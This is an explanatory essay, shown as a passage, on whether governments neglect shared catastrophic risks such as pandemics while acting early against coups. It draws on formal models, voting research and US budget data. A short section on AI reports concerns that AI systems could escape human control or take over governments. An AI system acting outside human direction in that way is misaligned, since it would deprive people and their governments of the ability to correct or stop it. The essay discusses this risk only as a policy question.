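# How governments divide their attention between shared catastrophic risks and threats to their own power

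## The claim and the terms it uses

A familiar claim in political economy, and in writing on catastrophic risk, is that governments neglect dangers shared by the whole population, such as pandemics and famines, but act hard and early against dangers to their own power, such as coups. People who make the claim usually explain it by incentives, since a ruler can often stay in office after a disaster that kills many citizens but not after a successful coup. Formal models of how rulers hold on to their supporters make this reasoning precise.

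For COVID-19, the first half of the claim predicts that governments spent little on early detection, protective equipment and vaccine research before 2020, however clearly scientists had described the danger, and spent heavily only once voters could see people dying. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, cite an estimate that the pandemic would cost the United States $16 trillion. That estimate, from October 2020, was based on a projection of 625,000 American deaths; confirmed deaths later passed 1.2 million.

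The claim predicts that governments guard against coups in advance. On 15 July 2016 part of the Turkish army tried to seize power from President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and failed within a day. If the claim is right, his government should have spent years watching and rearranging its officer corps before any plot was visible, and should have struck back quickly and with little regard for the consequences. The aftermath fits the claim, since within a week the government had declared a state of emergency and suspended or dismissed tens of thousands of soldiers, judges, teachers and officials. The years before fit it less well, since the plotters still managed to put tanks on a bridge in Istanbul. One pandemic and one coup can't settle whether the claim is true. A government that paid for vaccines and detection well before 2020 would count against it, and so would one that left known plotters in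 their commands.

### Shared hazards and threats to incumbents

A *diffuse catastrophic risk* is a small yearly chance of very large harm spread over a whole population, with no group that bears most of it. The last condition matters because people who know they will bear most of a harm can organise to prevent it. People who live on a flood plain can press for a dam, for example, but nobody knows in advance who will die in a pandemic.

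The *incumbent* is the person or group that holds government power now, and a *threat to incumbents* is anything that could remove them from it, by election, coup, uprising, assassination or conquest. Even coups are hard to count. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a study of irregular changes of power, reports that coups make up more than half of about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015 in Archigos, a data set on national leaders. The Global Instances of Coups data set lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. Nine more years cannot explain most of that gap, so the two data sets must use different definitions of a coup or a leader.

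The two categories also overlap. A nuclear war would kill citizens and end governments, and an invasion threatens both. The claim depends on a hazard's *removal probability*, the chance that the incumbent loses office if the hazard strikes. This probability is clearly high for a coup attempt but uncertain for a pandemic, where it may differ between a dictatorship and a democracy that will soon hold an election.

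The economist Amartya Sen built an argument on that difference. He observed that famines kill millions of people, but rulers never go hungry. A ruler who faces no elections and no free press therefore has little to lose from a famine. Elections, opposition parties and newspapers hold rulers responsible, and Sen argued in *Democracy as a Universal Value* (1999) that a democratic government which faces them cannot help but try to prevent famine. His main evidence was India, which had famines up to independence in 1947, including the Bengal famine of 1943, which killed between two and three million people. It had no substantial famine afterwards, although crops failed badly in several years. In *Democracy, News Media, and Famine Prevention*, Myhrvold-Hanssen (2003) disputes this, finding that Bihar had a famine in 1966–67 under democratic rule. He also objects that Sen relies on assumptions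 about human motivation that the record does not establish.

If Sen is right, rulers neglect a shared hazard as long as it cannot affect them, but political institutions can make the same hazard likely to remove them from power. The claim would then need a qualification, because the contrast between pandemics and coups would be large in some countries and small in others.

### Leader, regime and state

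"Threat to the government" can mean a threat to the leader, to the regime or to the state. The regime is the system of rule, which *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) defines as the formal and informal rules that determine which interests have a place in the ruling group and whether those interests can constrain the leader. The state is the territory and its sovereignty, whoever rules it.

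A leader, a regime and a state do not always fall together. In 1981, Islamic extremists assassinated Egypt's President Anwar Sadat in the hope of ending his secular regime. Hosni Mubarak, an officer and party official from Sadat's inner circle, quickly replaced him, and the regime survived, with the same group governing by the same basic rules. Egypt's existence as a sovereign country was never in question. In Iran in 1979, the Shah and his monarchy fell together, but the state survived under clerics with a quite different system. States are sometimes lost too. QoG, a catalogue of political data at the University of Gothenburg, has a variable for what replaced each fallen autocracy, and its categories include foreign occupation, loss of independence and rule by warlords.

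Egypt's pattern is common. Geddes and her co-authors collected data on 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010 and found that only about 45 percent of leadership changes brought the regime down, and fewer than a quarter led to democracy. A study's result can therefore depend on whether it tracks leaders or regimes. Geddes and her co-authors calculate that researchers who use a change of leader as a proxy for a change of regime underestimate the stability of autocracies by about 50 percent. Evidence that economic crises or disasters unseat leaders is, on its own, weak evidence that they bring down regimes.

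The levels also matter for motive, because the people who protect a leader may have other interests to protect. After Zine Ben Ali fled Tunisia in January 2011 following weeks of protest, soldiers and civilians who had supported his rule helped move the country towards democracy. Saying that "the government" defends itself doesn't specify who within it is defending what. Army spending mostly protects the state, a presidential guard protects one person, and a domestic intelligence service may do both.

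### Attention, money and effective action

Governments can respond to a danger in three ways that need not occur together. *Attention* means speeches, hearings and staff time. *Money* means what a government spends on the danger. *Effective action* means measures that make the harm less likely or less severe.

Attention is the easiest to give. In November 2026 President Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) points out that China's own record of the meeting was short and added little detail. A budget request also counts as attention until a legislature approves the money. The Biden administration's 2023 budget asked for $88.2 billion over five years to prepare for biological threats. A request of that size shows that officials had taken the danger seriously, but the request alone could not pay for vaccines.

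Governments can also attend to a subject but overlook the hazard it poses. Geoffrey Hinton, who won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, complained in a television interview that politicians were busy with AI's effects on discrimination, jobs and taxes, and had not grasped that AI might take over. The interview appears in translation in 观察者网's *中国对AI的理解，比美国政府要深入得多* (2026). A count of parliamentary speeches that mention AI would not reveal this omission.

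Action can cost a government almost nothing. Shulman and Thornley's list of ways to reduce nuclear risk includes taking American missiles off hair-trigger alert and agreeing to keep AI out of nuclear command systems. They doubt that all their nuclear measures together would cost more than $10 billion over a decade. Much coup-proofing, which means arranging the armed forces so that none of them can seize power, is also cheap. A ruler can post a popular general abroad or assign two rival units to guard the capital. Budgets therefore miss much of what governments do about both kinds of threat, and there is no reason to assume they miss the same share of each.

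### What counts as neglect

Low spending does not show neglect. It may be the right answer if a hazard is very unlikely, or if money can do little to reduce it. A government neglects a hazard when it leaves undone measures whose expected benefit to the public is greater than their cost. Suppose that a measure lowers the yearly chance of a disaster by Δp, that the disaster would cost L, and that the measure costs C a year. The measure is worth taking when

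Δp × L > C.

Shulman and Thornley do this calculation for pandemics about as bad as COVID-19. They set L at $16 trillion, so cutting the yearly risk by 0.2 percentage points is worth 0.002 × $16 trillion, or $32 billion a year. The world has seen roughly one such pandemic a century, so they put the yearly risk at about 1 percent, and the cut would remove about a fifth of it. Their programme consists mainly of the Biden administration's five-year proposals, extended for another five years, and a network that samples rivers and wastewater for new pathogens. The network would cost $18.4 billion to set up and $10.4 billion a year to run. The whole programme would average about $30 billion a year over ten years.

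The programme narrowly passes. At $30 billion a year, it has to reduce the risk by about 0.19 percentage points to pay for itself. Shulman and Thornley think a cut of a fifth "seems easily achievable", but this is a judgement. In their favour, the calculation leaves out every pandemic worse than COVID-19, and the $16 trillion estimate assumed about half the American deaths that followed.

For disasters without precedent, they use the same test with lives in place of dollars. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and they price a ten-year package against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters at less than $400 billion. If the package lowers the chance of such a catastrophe in that decade by 0.1 percentage points, and the world population is under nine billion, each American's risk of death falls by at least 0.055 percentage points. Across 330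 million people, that saves an expected 181,500 lives. At $7 million a life, the low end of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7 percent a year. About four-fifths of the benefit goes to Americans already alive, so the case does not depend on special concern for future generations.

This calculation uses the reduction in the risk of catastrophe, not the total risk, which nobody can measure. The evidence for the size of the reduction is thin. Shulman and Thornley defend their figure of 0.1 percentage points by asking the reader to imagine a large set of worlds like ours and consider whether the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. Many readers will think it would, but a finance ministry might reasonably ask for more evidence.

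Whether a government has neglected a risk also depends on whose benefits count. On these conservative figures, a $1 trillion measure with the same effect would cost the United States more than its own citizens would gain, but a group of countries that shared the bill could come out ahead. If only the benefits to its own citizens count, a government that declines to pay alone has not neglected the risk, though governments together may have.

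The same test applies to coups. A coup can bring repression or civil war, so citizens may benefit greatly when a government prevents one. Heavy spending on internal security is therefore evidence that rulers are protecting themselves at public expense only when it exceeds what the expected harm to the public would justify and the excess goes to keeping particular people in office.

Even clear evidence that governments neglect shared risks wouldn't establish why they do. Governments might underspend on pandemics because other countries share the benefits, or because small probabilities are hard to take seriously. In *Carl Shulman (Pt 2)*, an interview with Patel, Shulman makes the second point about AI, saying that once a danger falls to 1 percent or 0.1 percent, people round it to zero and carry on. Rulers could make that mistake without being selfish. To fully support the claim, the evidence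 has to show that governments protect more against hazards that are more likely to remove rulers from power, even after accounting for how likely, harmful and preventable each hazard is.

### Why people concerned with AI make the claim

Loss of control, in which AI systems act outside human direction in ways people cannot reverse, would harm everyone, as a pandemic does, and might also displace governments. In the interview with Patel, Shulman says that the major powers share an obvious interest in preventing AI from overthrowing them all. If rulers came to see loss of control as a threat to their own power, they might treat it like a coup rather than a pandemic. Early signs are mixed. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, ranked regime security first among six AI risks, according to Vesti.bg's *Двойният страх на Китай от изкуствения интелект* (2026). But he was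 referring to hostile people using foreign models, and Thorbecke notes in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* that Chen's essay did not mention human extinction.

### Kinds of evidence

Formal models show what a ruler who wants to stay in office would do under stated assumptions, though real rulers may behave differently. Budgets show what governments pay for, apart from the gaps already described. Election results can show whether voters reward prevention and relief, and survey experiments can isolate what changes a voter's opinion, though in an invented situation. Researchers can use cross-country statistics to estimate how often coups, lost elections and disasters go together with a leader's fall. Case histories show what officials knew, when they knew it and what they did next, but they cover few cases, often famous ones. Before-and-after comparisons come closest to testing motive,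 because they show whether a government changed its conduct once a shared hazard had reached the rulers themselves.

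## Models of what rulers protect first

### A worked example

A ruler governs 50 million people and has money for one of two programmes, which cost the same. Programme A pays for disease surveillance and vaccine research. It halves the yearly chance of a pandemic that would kill 0.5 percent of the population, from 2 percent to 1 percent. Programme B pays for a second guard force in the capital and for agents who watch the officer corps. It cuts the yearly chance of a successful coup from 5 percent to 3 percent.

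The pandemic would kill 250,000 people, so A saves an expected 2,500 lives a year (0.01 × 250,000). If the coup would be bloodless, B saves no lives, so A is clearly better for the public.

A ruler who wants only to stay in office would do a different calculation. A programme adds roughly

Δp × r

to the yearly chance of staying in office, where Δp is the cut in the hazard's yearly probability and r is its removal probability. A successful coup always removes the ruler, so r is 1 and B adds 2 percentage points. Suppose that a pandemic would cost the ruler office with probability 0.2. Then A adds 0.01 × 0.2, or 0.2 percentage points, which is a tenth of what B adds.

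The 0.2 figure is invented, and a real estimate would require data on how rulers lose office. The ranking can still be checked at the two extremes, where a pandemic never removes the ruler or always does.

| Chance that the pandemic removes the ruler | What A adds to yearly survival in office | What B adds | Lives per percentage point above which the ruler picks B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 points | 2 points | 1,250 |
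| 0.2 | 0.2 points | 2 points | about 1,390 |
| 1 | 1 point | 2 points | 2,500 |

If r is 0, the ruler is like Sen's rulers, who never go hungry in a famine, and A does nothing for the ruler's career. If r is 1, voters or rebels throw out every ruler who lets a pandemic happen, but A is still worth only half as much to the ruler as B, because B cuts its hazard by twice as many percentage points. Since r cannot exceed 1, accountability can't make A worth more than B here. If A instead cut the pandemic risk from 4 percent to 1 percent, A would be worth more than B whenever r was above two-thirds.

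Real rulers presumably care about their citizens as well as their office, and the last column of the table allows for that. When r is 0.2, a ruler who picks B, the guard force, gives up 2,500 lives to raise their chance of staying in office by 1.8 percentage points. They will do so only if each point is worth more to them than about 1,390 lives. Moving from no accountability to complete accountability doubles that threshold, from 1,250 lives to 2,500. Rulers who value a point at between those two figures switch away from the guard force, and rulers who value it more highly still pick it.

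The example leaves out the harm coups do. If this coup would start a civil war that killed 125,000 people, B would also save 2,500 expected lives a year, and a public-spirited ruler would have no reason to prefer A. The example also assumes that the ruler can fund only one programme. A ruler with money for both would fund both, so the model applies to what governments cut when money is short.

### Winning coalitions

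The example takes the removal probability as given. *Selectorate theory*, developed by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, tries to explain where the pressure on a ruler comes from. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) describes every political system by the sizes of two groups, the selectorate (S) and the winning coalition (W). The selectorate is everyone with an institutional say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the smallest group of them whose support keeps the leader in power. In a mass democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the electoral rules determine W. In a one-party state, the selectorate may be the party's members and the winning coalition a few powerful officials and generals.

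The leader can spend on public goods, which benefit everybody, or on private goods, such as monopolies and bribes, which go only to supporters. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues give the example of a leader with $1,000, enough to buy a public good worth $20 to each person in the country. If she needs ten supporters, she can give each of them $100 instead, and they will prefer the cash. If she needs more than 50, each would get less than $20, so they will prefer the public good. The size of the population doesn't affect her choice. In a country of 10,000 people, the public good would be worth $200,000 in total, but a leader who needs ten supporters still would not buy it.

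In the full model the leader buys both kinds of good, and she spends most efficiently when

V<sub>x</sub> / p = V<sub>g</sub> / W.

Here V<sub>x</sub> and V<sub>g</sub> are what a supporter gains from a little more of the public and the private good, and p is the price of the public good. W acts as the price of the private good, because the leader has to buy it for each of the W supporters. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) uses a version in which each supporter's satisfaction is the square root of the public good plus the square root of the private one. If we ignore the extra tax revenue that public goods bring in, they receive a share W / (W + p) of spending. If p is 100, a leader with 10 supporters spends 9 percent on public goods, a leader with 100 spends half, and a leader with 10,000 spends 99 percent.

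For a coalition of a given size, a larger selectorate makes members more loyal. A challenger can offer the entire budget to anyone who defects, but once in office he will prefer the people he likes best, and nobody knows in advance who they are. A defector therefore has only a W/S chance (the coalition's size divided by the selectorate's) of a lasting place in the new coalition. Suppose the challenger can offer a defector a single payment of 100, private payments are all anyone cares about, and people value next year's money at 95 percent of this year's. If W/S is 1 percent, the incumbent can keep her supporters by paying each about 5 a year. If W/S is 50 percent, she has to pay each about 9.5. Rulers with small coalitions and large selectorates can therefore keep more of the budget, and Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggest that they hold it as a reserve for paying cronies in a crisis.

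Disease surveillance is a public good in this sense, so the theory predicts that rulers with small coalitions will neglect it. According to the theory, private rewards give such rulers some protection from removal because the generals and ministers who receive them are often the people best placed to organise a coup. Spending on vaccines mostly doesn't provide this protection.

But the model fits catastrophic risk only loosely. In its equilibrium no leader loses power and no disaster occurs, so it describes routine spending, not insurance against rare events. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also count national security as a public good, alongside the rule of law and human rights. The theory therefore gives no reason to expect a government with a large coalition to favour defence over pandemic prevention.

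The statistical evidence for the theory is also weaker than it first appeared. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) re-estimated the main results from the 2003 book in which the theory's originators tested it. The book's measure of coalition size comes largely from existing democracy scores and has a correlation of 0.8 with democracy. To control for democracy, the book used only the part of the democracy score that coalition size could not explain. This credited coalition size with everything the two have in common, and Clarke and Stone prove that it gives the same estimate as leaving democracy out altogether. When they used the actual democracy score, 28 of 70 coefficients lost their statistical significance and another five became significant in the opposite direction. The book had credited the largest coalitions with nearly 13.5 extra years of life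 expectancy, an estimate Clarke and Stone consider more than four times too large.

The correction strengthened a few results, though, including those for the number of doctors and immunity to measles. These measures are closer to pandemic prevention than government spending or economic growth, where the theory did badly. Clarke and Stone describe the effects that remain significant as quite modest. The theory's originators replied in the same issue of the journal with new tests meant to separate coalition size from other elements of democracy. The evidence suggests that more democratic governments provide more public health, but nobody has firmly established whether coalition size is the reason.

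### Concentrated and diffuse interests

Citizens could press their ruler to choose Programme A, but they often don't. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). When a benefit goes to everyone in a large group, each member receives it whether or not they helped obtain it, so each would rather leave the work to others. Small groups with a lot at stake organise more easily, because each member's share of the gain can be worth the effort.

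Programme A lowers each citizen's yearly risk of death by 1 in 20,000. At Shulman and Thornley's value of $7 million a life, this is worth $350 a year to each person and $17.5 billion to the country. But a citizen who gives up a month of their own time to campaign for A barely changes the chance that the government adopts it, and gets the same protection as a neighbour who stayed at home. The supporters of Programme B are the ruler's family, the ministers and the officers of the guard, who would all lose a great deal in a coup. Many of them are already present when the ruler decides the budget.

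Neglect is not inevitable under Olson's argument. Large groups can organise when an association offers its members extra benefits, such as insurance or professional standing. Vaccine makers, unlike patients, have a concentrated interest in pandemic spending. His reasoning suggests that governments spend more on preventing shared hazards when an organised group would profit from prevention.

In later work, Olson gave a reason to expect more from autocrats. He compared a ruler to a bandit who settles in one place. As Bueno de Mesquita and Smith recount, such a bandit takes less than a roving one and gives his subjects security, because he expects to keep taxing them. A ruler who lives off taxes loses money when taxpayers die, whatever his chance of being removed from power. Deaths alone would give him only a weak incentive to prevent a pandemic. The pandemic in the example kills 0.5 percent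 of taxpayers, so cutting its yearly chance by one percentage point protects about 0.005 percent of revenue a year. A pandemic that also closed workplaces would cost the treasury far more, and a purely selfish ruler might then pay for some prevention.

### Reforms that endanger the ruler

Some measures that benefit the public also make it easier to replace the people in power. *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2006) models how rulers respond to such measures. An innovation makes the country richer, and the ruler can take a share of the gain, but it also erodes the advantages of incumbency. Acemoglu and Robinson call this danger the *political replacement effect*. A ruler who fears replacement may block the innovation.

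Acemoglu and Robinson find that blocking rises and then falls as political competition increases (a *non-monotonic* relation), so the least secure rulers are not the ones who block most. In an invented example of how this can happen, office is worth 100 to a ruler without the innovation and 110 with it.

- An entrenched ruler has a 98 percent chance of keeping office without the innovation and 96 percent with it. Accepting it raises the expected value of office from 98 to 105.6, so the ruler accepts.
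- A less secure ruler, who faces some competition, has an 80 percent chance without it and 60 percent with it. Accepting would lower the expected value from 80 to 66, so this ruler blocks.
- A ruler in a highly competitive system has a 40 percent chance without it and 50 percent with it, because rivals would exploit any refusal. Accepting raises the expected value from 40 to 55.

Rulers are therefore most likely to block development when they face limited political competition but could still lose power. Acemoglu and Robinson also find that external threats can reduce the incentive to block, since a ruler who keeps the country backward may lose it to a stronger neighbour. They offer the model as an explanation for why Britain, Germany and the United States industrialised in the nineteenth century while the landed aristocracies of Russia and Austria-Hungary held industry back.

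The argument is about economic development, and it applies to prevention only where prevention also weakens the incumbent. A vaccine stockpile doesn't threaten anyone in office, but independent epidemiologists and a press free to report outbreaks can, because the same freedoms help critics expose other failures. A ruler of the middling kind could therefore reasonably buy vaccines while silencing epidemiologists.

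In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's 2008 model, a leader faces both a rival within the existing rules and a revolutionary who wants to replace them. Public goods such as free assembly, a free press and open government make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue, but they also make a rebellion more likely to succeed. A leader who fears revolution can suppress these freedoms or try to appease people with more public goods. The choice depends partly on where the government's money comes from. Oil income and foreign aid keep arriving even if citizens are less productive, so rulers who have them can suppress freedoms without losing that income. In Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's statistical tests, governments with such income cut public goods when revolution threatened and were more likely to become more authoritarian, while governments without it increased public goods and democratised.

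A threat to the regime can give a ruler who depends on taxes a reason to provide more for the public, so rulers' efforts to protect themselves need not come at the public's expense.

A *commitment problem* can keep rulers and citizens from striking a bargain in which the ruler provides prevention and citizens let the ruler stay. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) describes this problem in its background paper on the Nobel Prize awarded to Acemoglu, Robinson and Simon Johnson. An elite can promise a reform that would benefit everyone, but people don't believe the promise because the elite will have an incentive to break it later. A promise made during a pandemic to fund preparation for the next one has the same weakness, because the ruler can drop it when the pressure has passed.

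### Elections and prevention

Several models give reasons to doubt the worked example's suggestion that elections should at least push governments in the right direction. These reasons apply even when voters are rational and want to be safe.

Gailmard and Patty (2019), in *Preventing Prevention*, study disaster prevention, which costs money now and brings benefits over many years. In their model, politicians know their own motives, but voters do not know them. Voters are certain that incumbents spend less on prevention than would be good for voters, yet they re-elect those incumbents at very high rates and would punish one who spent more.

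Suspicion of hidden motives could deter honest politicians from protecting the public against disasters. Suppose one politician in five wants to enrich friends in the construction business and always builds an expensive flood wall, while the rest are honest and build one in only a tenth of terms. A voter who sees a wall going up should then put the chance that the politician is dishonest at 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1), or about 71 percent. Voting the builder out could be sensible even if the voter knows the wall is worth building. Honest politicians who foresee this will avoid building walls, which makes a wall even stronger evidence of dishonesty.

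The more common explanation is that voters are short-sighted. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, find that American voters reward relief but not preparedness. However, *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* reports strong support for prevention and for candidates who pursue it. Short-sighted voters might respond to better information about the hazard, but the voters in Gailmard and Patty's model already know about the hazard and need a way to tell honest spending from dishonest.

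Elections can also lead governments to provide too much of the wrong kind of protection. In *Politics and the Suboptimal Provision of Counterterror*, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita (2007) distinguishes observable measures that work against a single tactic, as airport screening works against hijacking, from general measures that are hard to observe, such as intelligence work that could stop an attack of any kind. Screening protects people less than it appears to, because terrorists who find the airports well guarded can attack trains instead. But voters can see screening more easily than intelligence work, so a government whose priorities differ from theirs has an electoral reason to spend more on visible measures than security alone would justify.

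Much of the work that prevents pandemics, such as sampling wastewater or inspecting laboratories, is invisible when it succeeds. Under this model, a democratic government would neglect such work even if a pandemic were certain to cost it the next election, because voters could not tell whether a government had done the work or been lucky. Voters can easily see hospitals and vaccination centres opened during an outbreak. The model therefore predicts that governments will prefer relief to prevention, without assuming that they are indifferent to the deaths.

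Greater electoral pressure can reduce security. *Terrorism Prevention and Electoral Accountability* models a government, a voter and a minority community that all want to prevent attacks. If the voter cares more about terrorism, the government steps up the measures it controls directly. The minority community then cooperates less, and security may fall because its cooperation also helps stop attacks. Public health has similar cases, because outbreak investigations depend on people being willing to report symptoms and name their contacts. In the worked example, a higher removal probability always increased the ruler's interest in prevention, but in this model that interest may not lead to effective action.

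### Free riding between states

A government that cared only about its citizens' welfare might still underspend on reducing shared hazards when other countries receive part of the benefit. For example, a network that detects new diseases at their source might cost $5 billion a year and bring $17.5 billion a year in benefits, spread evenly over 20 countries. Each country would gain $875 million a year, so none would pay for the network alone, although together they would be $12.5 billion a year better off. Each would also prefer to stay out of an agreement while the others paid, because it would still benefit.

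The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that the difficulty of providing a global good depends on how national efforts combine. Some goods need only a *single best effort*. If one country deflects an asteroid, it saves everybody, and a large country may benefit enough to justify paying for the whole mission. Other goods depend on the *total effort* of all countries, as the climate depends on total emissions, and free riding is worst for these. A third group depends on the *weakest link*. The world eradicated smallpox only when the last country with the disease had stopped it, so rich countries had a reason to pay for vaccination in poor ones.

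Pandemic prevention depends on three kinds of effort. One laboratory can develop a vaccine for the world, each country that regulates dangerous research reduces the total risk somewhat, and an outbreak can begin wherever surveillance is poorest. Free riding would therefore lead countries to neglect some of these efforts more than others. Large, rich countries would do fairly well at vaccine research but badly at regulating dangerous research. Their support for surveillance abroad would depend on whether they think outbreaks there will reach them.

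Coup prevention has little of this problem. Neighbours may suffer from refugees or lost trade after a coup, but most of the benefit of preventing one stays in the country that pays, and much of it goes to the ruler. We'd therefore expect a contrast between pandemic and coup spending even if rulers were entirely unselfish towards their own citizens.

Counterterrorism shows that interdependence can also lead to overspending. If one country destroys a terrorist group that attacks several, all of them are safer, so each waits for the others to act. But extra guards at one country's airports may send the attackers to another country, so each has a reason to guard its airports more heavily than its neighbours do. Evidence that governments spend heavily on counterterrorism therefore doesn't support any explanation unless the spending is broken down by type of measure.

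### Rival explanations

Incentives to stay in office could explain a gap between the attention governments give to shared hazards and the attention they give to threats to incumbents, but so could free riding and at least four other factors.

Psychology alone may explain why rulers neglect shared catastrophic risks. In 1973, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the *availability heuristic*, the tendency to judge how likely an event is by how easily examples come to mind. Paul Slovic later found that people fear some hazards more than their death tolls would suggest, especially hazards that evoke dread and seem uncontrollable. Coups and terrorist attacks are more vivid than a pandemic that hasn't happened for a century. If this is the reason for neglect, spending on any hazard should jump after a memorable event and decline as memories fade. Rulers whose countries have had no coup for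 decades should neglect coups too, even though a coup would still remove them from power.

A second possibility is that governments give more attention to threats from hostile people. Plotters can watch the guards and strike when they are weak, so neglecting coups makes them more likely, whereas a natural epidemic isn't timed to exploit weak defenses. Some extra spending on adversaries is therefore rational, and people may also be angrier about intentional harm. To separate this explanation from self-protection, one can compare hazards that differ only in intent. Suppose a natural epidemic and a biological attack would kill the same number of people and be equally likely to unseat the government. If governments spend according to their risk of losing power, the two should receive similar effort. If they spend more on threats because an adversary is involved, the attack should receive much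 more.

Agencies and suppliers may matter more than rulers. Armies, police forces and arms manufacturers have staff and revenue that depend on particular budgets, and they defend those budgets whatever the current danger. If so, security spending should persist after a threat has faded, and it should go where the suppliers are. Spending on shared hazards should also be generous when a strong industry supplies the protection, as with dams. *Politically influenced counterterrorism policy and welfare efficiency* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2022) models two countries that face the same terrorists, with defence firms that lobby for more counterterrorism. In the model, when firms in only one country lobby for measures that attack the terrorists directly, total effort rises and terrorism falls, because the lobbying offsets some of the free riding and so can bring spending closer to what the public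 needs.

Finally, governments may want to reduce shared risks but lack the capacity. A ruler can transfer a general with one order, but a vaccination campaign needs clinics, refrigerated transport, population records and officials who turn up for work. If weak state capacity is the explanation, neglect of shared hazards should be worst in poor and badly administered countries, even where a disaster would bring down the government. Both prevention and relief should fail there. Capable autocracies should protect their people fairly well, which would be hard to explain if only the risk of losing power mattered.

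These explanations can all be partly true, and some reinforce each other. For example, a vivid attack frightens voters, which helps suppliers sell equipment, and the government buys it because voters can see it. High security spending is consistent with nearly all of the explanations, so telling them apart requires evidence from cases where their predictions differ.

### Predictions to test

1. **Removal probability raises effort.** If two hazards are equally likely, harmful and preventable, governments do more about the one that is more likely to unseat them. Large and lasting efforts against a hazard that rarely costs anyone office would count against this. Terrorism in established democracies is a good case to examine, as long as the visible measures are separated from the rest.

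2. **Accountability narrows the gap without closing it.** Governments that depend on many supporters and face real elections should do more about shared hazards than governments that don't. Where a coup is also a real possibility, they should still guard against it first. If well-run autocracies did as well as democracies, state capacity would be the better explanation.

3. **Governments neglect domestic hazards too.** Other countries gain almost nothing when a government strengthens buildings against earthquakes or raises river walls. If governments spend enough on these hazards and too little on pandemics, the cause is probably free riding. If they underspend on both, and prefer visible relief to quiet preparation, the election models do better.

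4. **Suppression peaks among moderately insecure rulers.** Rulers who face limited competition, and who could still fall, should be the most likely to hide outbreaks and punish people who report them. Secure rulers and rulers in highly competitive systems should do so less. A steady rise in suppression with insecurity would contradict the replacement model.

5. **Rulers act when a shared hazard reaches them.** Protection should increase soon after a hazard starts to threaten the people in power, beginning with measures that protect them personally. An equally large increase after a vivid disaster that put no ruler at risk would point to availability instead.

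## Comparing government budgets

If governments protect their own power before they protect the public, their budgets should reflect it. US spending on counterterrorism seems to fit this pattern. Friedman (2018) writes in *Priorities for Preventive Action* that the United States spends over $100 billion a year fighting terrorism, which kills about as many Americans as lightning and accidents with home appliances. But estimates of this spending differ in what they include, and some of the money also pays for protection against disease.

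The table compares US counterterrorism spending since the attacks of 11 September 2001 with some figures for pandemic preparedness. The counterterrorism figures come from *Counterterrorism Spending* (2018), a study by six budget and security specialists for the Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington. None of the figures in the table is adjusted for inflation.

| Budget line | Total | Average per year | Years | What the line includes |
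|---|---|---|---|---|
| US counterterrorism, with wars | $2.83 trillion | $177 billion | Fiscal years 2002–2017 | Homeland security, war funding for Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and related foreign aid, but not state, local or most classified spending |
| US homeland security | $979 billion | $61 billion | Fiscal years 2002–2017 | Federal measures against terrorism at home, such as guarding borders, airports and military bases (part of the line above) |
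| US health department's homeland security spending | $71 billion | $4.4 billion | Fiscal years 2002–2017 | Mainly defence against catastrophic threats and emergency preparedness (part of both lines above) |
| International aid for pandemic preparedness | $0.37 billion | $0.37 billion | 2019 | Health aid to poorer countries intended for preparedness |
| US request for biological preparedness | $88.2 billion | $17.6 billion | Five years from fiscal 2023 | A request to Congress, which is not the same as money spent |
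| Pandemic Fund, first round of grants | $0.34 billion | – | 2023 | Disease surveillance, laboratories and health workers in poorer countries |

Three-fifths of the counterterrorism total is war funding. The wars began as a response to terrorism, or at least the government presented them that way, but they became long campaigns against insurgents. The Stimson Center's method puts counterterrorism spending for 2010 at $235 billion. A count by the political scientist John Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart that leaves out the wars gives about $100 billion.

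Officials also had reasons to apply the counterterrorism label broadly. A 2011 law capped discretionary spending, the part of the federal budget that Congress sets each year, but exempted money for wars, so the Defense Department began to count ordinary costs as war spending. These costs rose from $10 billion a year in 2014 to $18 billion a year in 2017. Agencies also decided for themselves which programmes counted as homeland security. But the total leaves out whatever share of a $75 billion worldwide intelligence budget goes to counterterrorism. The Stimson Center says its estimate could be too high or too low.

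The two sides of the comparison overlap in the health department's budget line. It covers preparedness that could help in a natural epidemic, including biodefence work that grew after the anthrax letters of 2001, but the government funded it as protection against terrorists. This fits the explanation that governments respond more readily to hostile people than to nature. Even if all of it helped against pandemics, it would be only about a fourteenth of homeland security spending. However, the line does not include all preparedness spending, because agencies also fund public health work that they do not label as homeland security.

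In 2019, just before the COVID-19 pandemic, less than 1 percent of international health aid went to pandemic preparedness, according to an estimate by the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, a research centre in Seattle. In 2021 a panel advising the G20 group of large economies called for a new fund of $10 billion a year. The Pandemic Fund, which the World Bank has hosted since 2022, awarded about a thirtieth of that sum in its first grants.

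The United States has since cut some of its support. In August 2025 its health department began to wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, and in January 2026 the country's withdrawal from the World Health Organization took effect. The availability explanation predicts a burst of interest followed by cuts, but the same pattern would be expected if leaders had concluded that the pandemic no longer threatened their careers.

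### Does counterterrorism pay for itself?

Heavy spending on a rare danger can be sensible, because the spending may be the reason the danger is rare. Mueller and Stewart (2011), in *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security*, tested this by asking how many attacks the money would have to prevent. They calculate

benefit = p × L × R,

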